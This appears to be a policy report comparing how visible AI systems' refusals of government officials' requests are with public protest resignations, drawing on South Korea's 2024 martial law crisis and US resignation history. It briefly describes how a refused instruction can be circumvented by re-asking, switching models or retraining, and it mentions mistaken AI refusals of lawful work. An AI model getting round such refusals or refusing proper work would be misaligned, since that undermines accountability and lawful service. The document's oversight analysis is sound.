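# Visibility of AI refusals in government compared with public resignation in protest

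## Refusing, resigning and being heard: the basic ideas

Officials who object to an order can refuse to carry it out, and they can also resign and tell the public why. Government agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for part of their work, and these systems also sometimes refuse officials' requests. But an AI system that refuses does not resign, and the official who made the request may be the only person who sees the refusal. In *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, the research organisation Forethought raises a wider concern that accountability rests partly on officials and soldiers who refuse or slow down plainly unlawful orders, and that nobody will be left to do so as AI replaces them. AI systems that refused such orders would restore part of this check, but how much would depend on who heard about the refusals.

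In an invented case, a White House aide has access to an AI agent at the tax agency that can search taxpayer files and open audits on instruction. The aide tells it to find donors to the opposing party and open audits of them, a request that federal law forbids White House staff to make. The agent refuses. No audit begins, and the aide closes the chat window.

Suppose the aide gives the same order to a human official in the agency's audit division. The official refuses, resigns the next morning and publishes a letter describing the order. No audit begins in this case either, at least until the aide finds someone willing. But by noon reporters are calling the White House, and the donors know that someone wanted them audited.

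Both refusals leave the audits undone, and that is their blocking effect. The letter also has an informing effect, because it lets other people know what the aide asked for. The agent's reply has no informing effect because it goes only to the aide, who already knows about the request.

### Refusals, resignations, leaks and whistleblowing

In this report, an AI refusal occurs when an AI system declines to carry out all or part of an instruction, whether or not it gives a reason. The declined instruction is the request in its original words, and the requester is the official who gave it. Some AI refusals are mistaken refusals, in which the instruction was lawful and proper. For example, the tax agent might turn down a routine audit of a charity only because the file mentions a political party.

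An official resigns in protest by leaving office because of disagreement with an order or policy and stating that reason. The protest becomes public when people outside government learn the reason. If the official gives it only in a sealed letter to the minister, it is still a protest resignation, but voters do not learn why the official left.

People often confuse refusal and resignation with leaking and whistleblowing, which a person can do without refusing anything. A leak passes information to outsiders without permission, usually to a journalist and without the leaker's name. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing to somebody who may be able to act on it. That can be a reporter, but in the United States it is often a member of Congress or an inspector general, an official inside an agency who audits and investigates it and reports to its head and to Congress. Some leaks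 are therefore also whistleblowing, but a leak meant to embarrass a rival is not.

| | Does it stop the act? | Does anyone outside learn of it? | What does the person or system lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by an official who stays | Until somebody else agrees to do it | Only if somebody talks | Perhaps a promotion, perhaps the job |
| Private protest resignation | Only if the official also refused, and until a successor complies | No | The job |
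| Public protest resignation | As with a private one, though publicity may add pressure | Yes, under the official's name | The job, and sometimes a career |
| Leak | Not by itself | Yes, usually without a name | Nothing, unless investigators find the source |
| Whistleblowing | Not by itself, though the recipient may step in | A watchdog or legislature does, and the public may | Legally nothing in many cases, but retaliation happens |
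| AI refusal | Until the requester finds another route | Only if a person or a stored record reveals it | No post or salary |

The "other route" in the last row is circumvention, which means getting a refused instruction carried out by asking again, changing models or retraining the model. Human refusals have the same weakness, since an executive can ask another official.

### South Korea, December 2024

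On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in a televised address and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, which had the power to demand that he end martial law. Several officers refused their orders or delayed carrying them out that night without resigning.

Won (2025) gives the timetable in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*. Yoon declared martial law at 22:27. The army's helicopters needed clearance to cross Seoul, and Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times, starting at 22:46, because nobody would say clearly what the flight was for. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, about 40 minutes later than they otherwise would have, and at 01:02 the lawmakers who had managed to get in voted to end martial law. Kim's refusals worked without publicity, and they needed no moral argument because the purpose of the flight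 had not been explained.

Blocking was less consistent elsewhere. Won also describes how the legal director of the military counterintelligence command and all six of her colleagues objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers. Troops entered the commission anyway, took the duty officers' phones and photographed the computer system, according to the judgment that removed Yoon from office in April 2025 (The Asia Business Daily, *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*). The court attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance" of duties by soldiers and police. It did not say how much each contributed, so it is unclear how much the 40 minutes mattered.

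By the next morning South Koreans knew about the decree, the soldiers, the vote of 190 to 0 and one protest resignation. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Justice Inspector General Submits Resignation* reported on 4 December that Ryu Hyuk, who headed internal inspections at the Justice Ministry, had submitted his resignation during the night. The newspaper's *'Anti-Martial Law Resignation' Ryu Hyuk* reported that he told the broadcaster MBC that day that martial law came from a judgment "close to mental confusion". The publisher of his memoir, *Just one resignation*, calls him the only public official who resigned in defiance of martial law. Because Ryu commanded no troops, his resignation had an informing effect but hardly any blocking effect, the reverse of what Colonel Kim achieved over the radio.

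The commanders' refusals became public more slowly. On 6 December the head of the special forces, Kwak Jong-keun, said on an opposition lawmaker's YouTube channel that he had defied the defence minister's order to drag lawmakers out of the building, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). Four days later The Star's *South Korea's Yoon gave orders to 'drag out' MPs during martial law* (2024) reported Kwak's testimony that the order had come from Yoon personally. In February 2025 Colonel Cho Sung-hyun told the Constitutional Court that he had decided not to pass on an order to help remove lawmakers, and had halted follow-up units before they crossed the Seogang Bridge. Cho was the only witness the justices themselves had requested up to that point, according to Asia News Network's *Court adds extra hearing to impeached South Korean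 President Yoon’s trial* (2025).

Later evidence made both men look less like refusers. In December, Kwak claimed he had told troops not to enter the Assembly. But in February a brigade commander testified that Kwak had relayed the president's order to break down the door and, if necessary, cut the electricity (The Asia Business Daily, *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*). A court sentenced Kwak to nine years in September 2026. It found that he had played the leading part in sending special forces to the Assembly and in trying to block the vote, but took into account his long cooperation with investigators (최, 2026, *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년*).

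Almost two years later, a court still has to decide whether Cho's refusal, the best known of that night, was a refusal at all. The defence ministry decorated the colonel in September 2025 for refusing illegal orders. Prosecutors then obtained evidence that Cho had first told soldiers at the bridge to take their batons, go in and remove people, and had told them to stand by only at around 1 a.m., about when the Assembly voted, as Yu (2026) reported in *Special prosecutor indicts ex-Capital Defense Command brigade chief*. One special prosecutor had judged Cho's conduct passive or a refusal and brought no charge, but a second indicted Cho in August 2026. Cho's defence is that the colonel took the deployment for an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and deliberately kept the troops at the bridge to avoid a confrontation. The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* gives both sides.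 The trial opened in November, as 박 (2026) reported in *'서강대교 회군' 조성현 첫 재판…法, 종합특검에 "부동의 진술조서 현출 안 돼" 지적*.

Some refusals were also partial. Won credits the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, with not cooperating in the arrest of lawmakers, but notes that he did send police to the Assembly. A court sentenced him to 12 years, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*.

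For the comparison with AI, it matters that officers who never resigned still informed the public, so a refusal can become known without a resignation. But they informed the public through parliamentary hearings, an impeachment trial and criminal cases, which took place because martial law had failed. Yoon's decree banned the Assembly's activities. If the decree had held, generals would have had no committee to testify to, so in that sense informing the public depended on first blocking martial law.

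The exact orders were also hard to establish afterwards. Kwak received his in a secret phone call. The Korea Times (2025) reported the former defence minister's claim that he had said *yowon* (commandos), not *euiwon* (lawmakers). Another commander withdrew earlier testimony in December 2025, saying television and YouTube had "distorted" his memory, according to Lokmat Times.

### Models, agents, logs and developers

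Instructions to an AI system usually arrive as text, which a computer can store word for word. How the agency sets up the system determines whether the text is stored and who can read it.

An AI model is a program that has learned to respond to requests by training on very large amounts of text and other data. Programmers do not write rules for its answers or for most of its behaviour. The developer is the company that trained the model, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, not the agency that uses it. Much of a model's tendency to refuse certain requests comes from this training, though an agency or supplier can add its own instructions and filters.

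A model that only answers questions can draft a list of donors if somebody pastes in the names. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so it can take a series of steps towards a goal, such as querying the taxpayer database, comparing the results with campaign records, opening a case and sending the notice. An agent's refusal may have a greater blocking effect. If a chatbot declines, a clerk can still do the work by hand, but if an agent declines and the agency no longer employs the clerk, the work may be delayed.

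A system log is a file in which a computer records events as they happen, such as a login, a search or an incoming request, usually with the time and the account. An ordinary log may show that the aide used the agent at 14:10 but not what the aide asked it to do. A refusal record would also include the request, the system that received it, the fact that the system declined, and what happened next.

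Agencies get models in roughly three ways. They can buy access from the developer, whose computers receive each request and send back the answer. They can buy it from a cloud company, which runs the model in its own data centres. Or they can run a copy on their own network, which may have no internet connection. The aide would see much the same screen each time, but the log would be stored in a different place, and the developer might see all, some or none of the requests. Even when requests pass through the developer's computers, the contract may require zero data retention, meaning the developer keeps no copy of the requests or answers. Forethought notes that government contracts often require this.

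### How much AI the US government uses

The best public count of the US federal government's uses of AI is an annual inventory. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, compiles it from lists made by agencies. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), and other press accounts of OMB's April 2026 release give the same total. About half of these uses, 1,818, were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

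The rate of growth is less certain. GovExec compares the total with 1,757 uses the year before, an increase of 105%. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives 2,133 for that earlier year, which would make the increase about 69%. The 2,133 count may include agencies that reported late.

Agencies label 445 of the AI uses "high-impact" because the results can influence decisions that affect people legally or materially. That number comes from a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026), which attributes 215 of the uses to the Department of Veterans Affairs, 114 to the Justice Department and 55 to Homeland Security. A hypothetical AI tax agent that opens audits would presumably qualify as high-impact.

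A "use" in the inventory is an application, such as summarising documents or predicting which claims need attention, and one entry may stand for a tool with ten users or ten thousand. Many entries could never produce an AI refusal, because a program that only scores claims cannot decline an instruction. The count is also incomplete, since OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report everyday commercial AI products together instead of listing each one. GAO, the audit office of Congress, notes that the Defense Department is exempt from some of the statutory and public reporting. The inventory therefore contains little information about AI in the one department where an order might resemble those given in Seoul.

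## How public resignation constrains an executive

An executive who wants something improper done usually needs officials to do it, and any of them might refuse, leave and tell the public why. This can restrain the executive even when nobody resigns, because advisers will warn against an order that is likely to prompt a damaging resignation letter. But several things have to happen before a letter does any damage, and any of them might not happen.

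### From one order to the next

The invented tax official could resign and publish a letter only because the aide's order reached somebody who would object to it, and executives can often avoid such people. In 2025 the US tax agency agreed to give Homeland Security staff access to the tax data of undocumented immigrants. Lueders (2025), in *It Takes Guts to Quit on Principle*, reports that Melanie Krause, the agency's acting head, had no part in the talks and learned of the deal after Treasury representatives described it to Fox News. By this account, Krause could resign over the agreement but had no chance to refuse it.

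For a resignation to constrain an executive, an official who receives the order must refuse to carry it out. If a tax official opens audits of donors as ordered and resigns a month later, the resignation comes too late to spare the donors, and the resignation letter implicates the official. An official who refuses but stays usually has to keep quiet in public. Resigning frees the official to speak, and reporters may notice the departure.

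The official also has to give the reason for resigning, and that reason has to reach people who can act on it. A newspaper may not print a letter from someone its readers have never heard of, and describing a classified order may be a crime. Even wide coverage changes little unless somebody responds. Legislators can hold hearings, judges can reject the government's requests, and voters can punish the governing party, but a legislature controlled by the president's party may choose not to investigate.

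After a public resignation, the executive has to expect that officials may expose later orders too. Suppose an order is worth B to the executive, p is the chance that an official exposes it, and D is the political damage from exposure. The order is not worth giving if p × D is larger than B. If the order is worth 10 and the damage would be 200, any chance of exposure above 5% deters the executive. Few executives calculate this explicitly, but it explains how resignations can be rare and still constrain them.

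The threat of public resignation can constrain an executive less over time. If the last resignation letter caused only two days of bad headlines, the executive will expect the next one to do less damage, and appointing people who rarely object makes another letter less likely. An AI refusal that only the requester sees carries no risk of public exposure.

### Exit, voice and the quiet departure

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people disappointed by a firm or an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of changing it, which he called voice. A customer who leaves hurts a firm even without complaining, because the firm loses the sale. A government can usually replace an official who leaves, so an official's exit needs voice to have much effect.

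The political scientist Edward Weisband and the law professor Thomas Franck used these terms in *Resignation in Protest* (1975), the best-known study of the subject. They wanted Americans to excuse and even reward officials who "'exit' with 'voice'" (quoted in Davis, *Muslim Ban or Otherwise*).

American officials have mostly resigned without protesting publicly. In 1970 Anthony Lake and three other aides left Henry Kissinger's staff at the time of the invasion of Cambodia but did not make their reasons public. The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017) calls that year's resignations "quiet and unnoticed". Lake later became national security adviser.

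Some senior officials still leave without publicly stating an objection. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll resigned in 2026 with a post that praised the defence secretary and mentioned no concerns, according to PBS News' *Driscoll offers no reason for his exit as Army secretary*. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, left the same year. Responsible Statecraft describes her as an outsider among Trump's advisers as he moved away from his promises to keep the country out of war, but her departure mostly drew good wishes for her husband. If either objected to an order, the public did not learn it from the resignation.

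When officials resign without publicly explaining why, the executive can also supply the reason. Thomas Corry, a spokesman for the health department, reportedly resigned in March 2025 over Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s response to a measles outbreak, but did not discuss it publicly. Kennedy then said on Fox News that Corry had been about to lose the job anyway. David Lebryk, the Treasury's highest-ranking career official, left in January 2025 after a clash with Elon Musk's team over access to government payment systems, and he too made no public comment. As Lueders recounts, Musk responded by claiming, without evidence, that Treasury staff had instructions to approve payments even to terrorist groups.

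A quiet exit can still matter in the long run. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, a critique of Weisband and Franck, cites Thomas Jefferson, who left George Washington's cabinet in 1793 without openly criticising the president. Jefferson then led the first opposition party to victory over the policies he had disliked. Modern officials may do something similar on a smaller scale. *Quitting in Protest, but to Where*, a 2026 conference paper that uses LinkedIn data, finds that officials who care about policy leave disproportionately for non-profits and continue to influence policy from there.

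But resignations can also make the next refusal less likely. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) presents a mathematical model in which officials choose how hard to work and whether to stay. When a president imposes policy from the centre, some officials quit to avoid taking part. Moderates are the most likely to leave, since officials with more extreme views may be willing to wait for a president they prefer. After power has passed several times between opposed presidents, only extremists and poor performers remain in the agency. Presidents in the model still have strong incentives to impose policy, so losing staff does not by itself restrain them.

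### How often officials protest, and what becomes of them

Weisband and Franck studied senior officials who resigned during the twentieth century. They classed a resignation as a protest if the official publicly criticised the government at any time from six months before leaving to two years after. The criticism had to be "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable". They applied the same test to Britain, and Shapiro reports the results.

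| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigners who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who later regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

Only 11.8% of the American officials who resigned in protest returned to government in any job, compared with 35.8% of those who left quietly. The protesters' percentages could come from a group as small as 34 people, with four returning and one of them regaining an equal post, so a few different careers could have changed these percentages considerably.

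Weisband and Franck concluded that officials who resigned in protest could expect ostracism. Shapiro objected that such an official might stay out of government because another party had won the election, or because he no longer wanted a government job. Even if Shapiro is right, fear of punishment may deter officials. The American Conservative lists near-certain reprisal and the shame of being called a "quitter" among the reasons presidential appointees rarely resign in protest.

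British ministers keep their seats in Parliament when they resign from office, so they still have a political base and somewhere to speak. Weisband and Franck therefore proposed filling the US cabinet with members of Congress who would keep their seats. Shapiro thought the comparison with Britain almost meaningless. In his view, the British opposition has few ways to get inside information and depends on ministers who break ranks, while the American system relies less on individuals because Congress can check the president. If Shapiro is right, an American resignation matters most when Congress is not checking the president.

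Clark (2021), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, found more than 100 "principled resignations" from Donald Trump's first administration. Her definition covers any resignation that came with some indication that the official disagreed with something the administration did or Trump said. It is looser than Weisband and Franck's because the indication need not be loud. Clark started with published lists of people who had left the administration and looked for evidence of protest. She found others through news coverage of those departures, and used Google and Twitter to find resignations after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

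Of the people Clark counted, 55 were full-time federal employees: 21 civil servants, seven Obama appointees and 27 Trump appointees. Another 87 held part-time positions, mostly on advisory boards and committees. Many resigned together. In August 2017, after Trump's comments on the white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, all 17 members of the president's arts committee resigned, as did 12 members of his manufacturing council. After the Capitol attack, 23 Trump appointees resigned, including two cabinet secretaries. Many of those who resigned wrote letters, and dozens published op-eds.

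Most of these resignations probably told the public little that it did not already know. Trump made the Charlottesville comments at press conferences, and Clark thinks most resigners wanted to distance themselves from policies or rhetoric, not to avoid a task. A few did reveal an instruction, and two of those come closest to the tax official's letter. The ambassador to Vietnam wrote that Washington had asked him to press Hanoi to accept more than 8,000 deportees, most of them war refugees. A spokesman for the immigration enforcement agency said he had told officials that their public statements about raids were wrong, and that they had asked him to deflect.

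Clark believes protest resignations were much more common under Trump than before, but she knows of no comparable list for earlier presidents to check her count against. Lists of departures favour prominent people and leave out officials who objected but gave no sign of it. Her count also doesn't include how many officials received similar orders and stayed.

Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group critical of Trump, used a narrower test for resignations in his second term. CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest* counts 72 officials who resigned publicly after being asked to do something they believed was illegal or contrary to their oath. They include 21 staff of the former US Digital Service, who signed a joint letter.

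Whether a resignation counts as a protest can depend on whose account one accepts. CREW includes Krause and writes that she refused to give access to tax data. Lueders describes her as shut out of the talks and takes her reasons from an anonymous source in the Washington Post. Weisband and Franck's test requires attributable criticism, so the Post report alone would not make her a protester.

### Resigning over a direct order

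In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate scandal and wanted Nixon's White House tapes. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left the same night, though accounts differ on whether he resigned or was fired. Solicitor General Robert Bork then fired Cox, and the press called the night's events the Saturday Night Massacre.

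The refusals delayed Cox's firing by only a few hours, but they had a much larger effect by informing the public. Shapiro, though sceptical of protest resignations in general, credits Richardson and Ruckelshaus with helping to force Nixon to give up the tapes, get a new special prosecutor appointed and start the House's impeachment inquiry.

Part of the credit may belong to Bork, who fired Cox as Nixon asked. Bork told a congressional subcommittee that the White House's decision was final and that a third resignation would have crippled the Justice Department. He said Richardson and Ruckelshaus had both thought he should stay if he fired Cox. After the firing, Bork kept the prosecution team running and appointed Leon Jaworski to lead it.

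Richardson's public account was also incomplete. Few people knew at the time that, during the week before the firing, he had helped the White House press Cox to accept compromises that would have limited the search for further evidence. As Shapiro notes, a resigning official wants to justify himself as well as explain, so the public may get a selective account of the order.

In February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered prosecutors to drop a corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. The government would have kept the right to refile the charges, and Bove's critics said he wanted leverage over Adams on immigration. Danielle Sassoon, the acting head of the federal prosecutors' office in Manhattan, resigned on 12 February, and six other prosecutors soon followed, according to Lueders.

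One of them, Hagan Scotten, wrote that the government may not use criminal charges to make an elected official support its policies. He expected Bove to find someone "enough of a fool, or enough of a coward" to file the motion. "But it was never going to be me," he added, as quoted by Above the Law. Bove signed the motion himself, along with two other prosecutors.

Ryan Crosswell, a Justice Department lawyer who resigned a few days later, wrote in his letter that Bove had asked for the names of two trial attorneys who would sign, had made clear there would be consequences if nobody did, and had admitted that he had not assessed the strength of the evidence. An ordinary court filing would not have revealed any of that.

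On 2 April Judge Dale Ho dismissed the charges, as the government wanted, but did so permanently, so the Justice Department could no longer threaten Adams with them. Ho wrote that a dismissal that allowed the charges to return would make the mayor's freedom seem to depend on carrying out the administration's immigration priorities. Scotten had made a similar argument, though Ho could have reached the same view from the motion itself.

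These prosecutors' letters reached the public within days, but John Murdock's took months. Murdock, a lawyer who had worked at the Interior Department for 18 years and called himself a conservative Christian, sent his resignation letter to his supervisor in 2026. His protest was private until the Guardian and Public Domain obtained the letter. In it, he wrote of "a deeply troubling assault on the rule of the law", according to SEJ's *Veteran Interior Dept. Lawyer Resigns In Protest, Claims Lawlessness* (2026), which quotes the Guardian's October report.

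Sommer (2026) reposted a newsletter's summary of Murdock's complaints. Murdock objected to exempting a huge sale of oil and gas leases in the Gulf of Mexico from environmental laws, and to a plan to pay a French company nearly $1 billion to abandon wind leases. The department called this "one former employee's personal disagreement". The summary mentions no order that Murdock himself refused, so his letter seems to have informed the public without blocking anything.

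### Threatening to resign

Officials can sometimes constrain an executive by publicly threatening to resign. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration announced lie detector tests for all officials with access to highly classified information. Secretary of State George Shultz told reporters that he would leave the minute the government told him it did not trust him. The White House quickly backed down, according to a teaching page from Brown University.

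Shultz also objected strongly, in private, to selling arms to Iran in exchange for hostages, but the sales went ahead and he stayed in office. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson later criticised him for threatening to resign over his personal honour but not over these sales. The lie detector plan that prompted his threat was already public, whereas telling reporters about the arms sales would have exposed a secret operation. It is therefore hardest to threaten resignation publicly over a secret order, even though the public may have the most to learn in such cases.

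Officials can constrain an executive by threatening to resign, even if they make the threat only inside the government. In March 2004 the leaders of the Justice Department threatened to resign if President George W. Bush renewed a secret warrantless surveillance programme that the department had concluded was illegal. Bush changed the programme to comply with the law. Clark's account comes from a New York Times article published in May 2007, more than three years later.

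In January 2021, Trump planned to replace the acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, and use the Justice Department to overturn the election he had lost. Senior appointees threatened to resign together, and Trump backed down. Newspapers reported the episode later that month.

In both cases the president gave way before the public knew about the dispute. Presumably he foresaw what would follow if most of the department's leaders left at once, starting with reporters asking why. The number of officials probably mattered too, because a president can replace one official overnight but would struggle to replace a department's whole leadership. Clark argues that a joint threat by prominent officials may give them room to resist that none of them has alone.

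Two successes do not show how often such threats work. Failed threats that nobody carries out may never become known. The officials in 2004 also had a legal argument, which may have persuaded Bush by itself. Still, the two episodes suggest that the informing effect can constrain a president in advance if he believes that the officials would leave and that people would find out why.

### How much resignations change

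Most protest resignations have achieved less. Nathaniel Brought, who ran an administrative office at the National Institutes of Health, resigned in February 2025 with a fiery letter denouncing Trump. His LinkedIn post about it drew dozens of warm responses but, as far as Lueders could tell, no specific comment from the White House. The Nation (2023) argues that people remember Richardson's resignation and Defense Secretary James Mattis's in 2018 because such resignations are rare. If so, each letter may get less attention as more officials write them.

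The government can also fill the vacancies with more willing people. Jim Jones, the head of the food division at the Food and Drug Administration, resigned over mass firings, and the agency replaced him with a lawyer who appeared to have little experience of food regulation and who hunted with the president's eldest son. After six members of the presidential council on HIV/AIDS resigned in 2017, Trump fired the rest. An executive who wants fewer objectors in government may welcome their resignations. Bove said in 2025 that anyone who could not support the department's mission would find "templates for resignation letters" online.

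Policies often continue after an official resigns in protest. Joe Kent, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned in March 2026, less than three weeks into the US-Israeli war on Iran. He blamed the war on "pressure from Israel and its powerful American lobby", according to Consortium News' *A Crack in US War Machine & a Slap in Trump’s Face* (2026). Kent later told an interviewer that he had left partly because he knew his resignation would reach Trump. But PBS News reported that fighting in the Middle East was starting again when Driscoll left the Army later that year.

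A policy that prompts a resignation is sometimes reversed for other reasons. In November 2020 the Justice Department's chief voter-fraud prosecutor stepped down from that post after Attorney General William Barr dropped a 40-year-old limit on investigating elections before their results were final. The department restored the limit soon after Joe Biden took office. The change of president seems a likelier cause than the prosecutor's protest.

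When enough people leave, the government may struggle to do their work. A Revolving Door Project tracker lists departures after an immigration agent killed Renee Good in January 2026. At least six leaders of the Justice Department unit that investigates police killings resigned over the handling of the case, and six veteran prosecutors left the US attorney's office in Minnesota. By early February, another eight lawyers there had left or said they would. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, at least three top officials resigned in August 2025 and other staff walked out, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *CDC in turmoil after officials resign in protest* (2025).

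Erica Newland, a former Justice Department lawyer whom Clark discusses, came to think that she and her colleagues should have withheld their services altogether. By narrowing Trump's travel bans, they had made the bans easier for the courts to accept. Her argument is about the blocking effect, so it would hold even if nobody read the lawyers' letters.

Shapiro objects that resignations can also stop good policies. A president may be unable to answer a resigning official without revealing secrets, and a threat to resign might make the president abandon an unpopular but necessary option. Weisband and Franck thought that protest resignations improved public debate even when the official was wrong about the policy. Shapiro replied that people praise Richardson because they are glad of what followed his resignation. His point seems right about any single resignation, but it does not show that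 the public would be better off hearing from fewer officials.

Research on British ministers comes closest to measuring how resignations affect public opinion. Dewan and Dowding (2005), in *The corrective effect of ministerial resignations on government popularity*, asked whether a government recovers support when a minister leaves over a controversy. A before-and-after comparison would mislead, because the controversy itself lowers support and prime ministers tend to act once the polls have fallen. The researchers therefore used the minister's age as an instrument, a factor that changes the chance of a resignation but should not otherwise affect the government's popularity. They found that resignations raised support above what it would have been had the minister stayed.

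The study mainly concerns resignations in which the minister is the problem and the government gains by removing him, rather than resignations in protest, which are meant to have the opposite effect. In a London School of Economics blog post on the fall of the defence secretary Liam Fox, Dewan describes how prime ministers wait until a controversy hurts them in the polls, then let the minister go and usually recover.

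An official who resigns over an unlawful order does not rid the government of a scandal and may start one. *Making a Hasty Brexit* (Adolino 2019), a conference draft, reports that Dewan and Dowding expected resignations over policy to hurt the government, because voters would see a split in the governing party.

British protest resignations get attention. Prospect observed in June 2026 that resignation letters are among the most widely read things ministers write, and that they now spread on social media within minutes. Their effect on voters is harder to establish. Adolino counts 34 members of Theresa May's government, nine of them from the cabinet, who resigned over Brexit between June 2017 and April 2019. May announced her departure the following month, but by then Parliament had rejected her Brexit agreement three times, and the dispute that led her ministers to resign was also driving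 voters away.

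## What personal sacrifice tells the public

When an official resigns and calls an order unlawful, most people cannot check the claim because they have not seen the order. The executive may well reply that the official misunderstood it or bears a grudge. But people can see that the official gave up a job. Economists and political scientists call this a costly signal, an act that is evidence of sincerity because an insincere person would not give up so much to do it.

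Suppose two officials at the tax agency each claim that the White House ordered audits of its opponents. One is telling the truth and the other wants to embarrass the president. If they lose nothing by making the claim, both will make it, and the public cannot tell which one is honest. Now suppose that nobody listens to an official who has not resigned, and that by resigning each would lose salary, pension and standing worth 100 to them. The honest official resigns because having the truth known is worth 150 to them, while the dishonest one stays because embarrassing the president is worth only 40. The public can then infer that an official who resigns is honest.

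The inference works only because the sacrifice lies between 40 and 150. If resigning meant a loss of 30, both officials would resign. If it meant a loss of 200, neither would, and the public would hear nothing.

Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* (2026), a blog post about the Justice Department resignations that January, makes the same point about people who give up a lot. It adds that a public resignation can create common knowledge, where everyone knows about the problem and knows that everyone else knows. This can matter to a legislator who will oppose the president only if others do too.

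An official who makes a personal sacrifice to protest an order shows the public that they believe it is wrong. The sacrifice is only weak evidence that they are right, because a sincere official can still misread the law.

### What officials give up

The ethicist J. Patrick Dobel treats resignation as a question of integrity. Officials promise to meet the obligations of their office, which presumes that they can keep promises, do the work competently and have some effect. If they can no longer do any one of these, they have a moral reason to leave. The Foreign Service Journal (2022) offers Dobel's criteria to American diplomats who are thinking of resigning. It notes that most State Department employees have disagreed with policy at some point, but most would resign only after serious thought.

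Many of the reasons for resignation in Dobel's model have nothing to do with an improper order. *Why Do Korean Elected Mayors Resign?* (2020) applied the model to 178 resignations between 1998 and 2014. The most frequent reasons included moral conflicts and an inability to influence decisions, but also violations of legal, professional or moral norms. A mayor may resign after being caught breaking the law or after refusing to break it, so voters need to know why the mayor resigned.

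Integrity alone does not require an official to resign publicly. Dorf on Law's *Justifying the DOJ Resignations on Principled and Consequentialist Grounds* (2025) points out that the prosecutors in the Adams case could have left quietly if they had cared only about not taking part in something they thought was wrong. By making their objections public, they also blew the whistle, and giving up their jobs made them easier to believe.

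Military writers have argued most about what a resignation communicates. Yvonne Chiu of the US Naval War College, in The Strategy Bridge's *Exit as Voice*, calls it a "speech act", an act that itself makes a statement. Serving generals and admirals may not speak on political issues in their official capacity, so resigning is one of the few ways they can protest publicly. Chiu considers the sacrifice real but bearable, because the officer breaks with the institution and gives up future increases in retirement benefits but is otherwise about as well off as after early retirement.

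Chiu also insists that officers state their reasons. Lieutenant General Gregory Newbold cited family when he retired in 2002, and did not say until four years later that he regretted not having publicly opposed the invasion of Iraq. Major General John Batiste turned down a promotion to lieutenant general in 2005 and cited his opposition to Iraq policy, so the public could see both what he gave up and why.

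In *Resign in Protest?*, Feaver (2017) argues that advocates of resigning in protest exaggerate its benefits and understate its drawbacks, since officers can already advise their superiors privately. *On Resignation* adds that a protest by a top commander would politicise the military and probably fail to change the decision. By contrast, *Taking a "Pro" Position on Principled Resignation* holds that generals remain moral agents, and that organisations run serious risks when senior people keep quiet about serious wrongs. *Dissent, Resignation, and the Moral Agency of Senior Military Professionals* (2016) also defends senior officers' right to dissent.

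This disapproval probably makes the rare resignation more informative, because an officer who expects colleagues to condemn him for resigning needs a strong reason to do it. If the services came to admire officers who resigned over ordinary policy disputes, more would resign, and the public would learn less from each resignation.

Robinson (2018), in *Danger Close*, tested whether criticism that could harm the critic's career moves public opinion. In December 2016, 1,000 Americans read short news stories in which a president proposed a military intervention. Depending on the version, a senior officer supported the plan, opposed it or did not appear. Support from the officer raised approval of the intervention by 2 percentage points, while opposition lowered it by 8. Robinson takes this as evidence for costly signalling, since contradicting the president can harm an officer's career.

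Robinson also varied how the opposition reached the public. A serving officer's statement lowered approval by about 5 points, a leaked memo by nearly 10 and a retired commander's television interview by nearly 11. The differences among the three were not statistically significant, but if personal sacrifice alone explained the effect, the order would be reversed, because the retired commander had the least to lose. The officer's opposition also had nearly three times as much effect on people with high confidence in the military as on everyone else. Much of the effect seems to have come from reputation, which suggests that people can believe a source that makes no sacrifice. The experiment did not include a resignation.

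### Officials who gain by leaving

Some officials benefit from resigning. Josh Paul, who worked on public affairs in the State Department bureau that handles arms transfers, was little known outside the department until he resigned in October 2023 over the supply of weapons to Israel. Major newspapers covered his departure at length, thousands of people praised it on LinkedIn, and about a year later he launched a lobby group, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Resign from the State Department?* Other officials write memoirs, as Ryu Hyuk did in South Korea, or find better-paid work.

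These gains weaken the signal if officials expect them. Suppose a television network offers former officials contracts worth 70. In the earlier example, the net cost of resigning falls from 100 to 30, and the dishonest official resigns too. A gain nobody could have predicted does not have this effect. Paul left after eleven years in the department and could hardly have counted on becoming well known.

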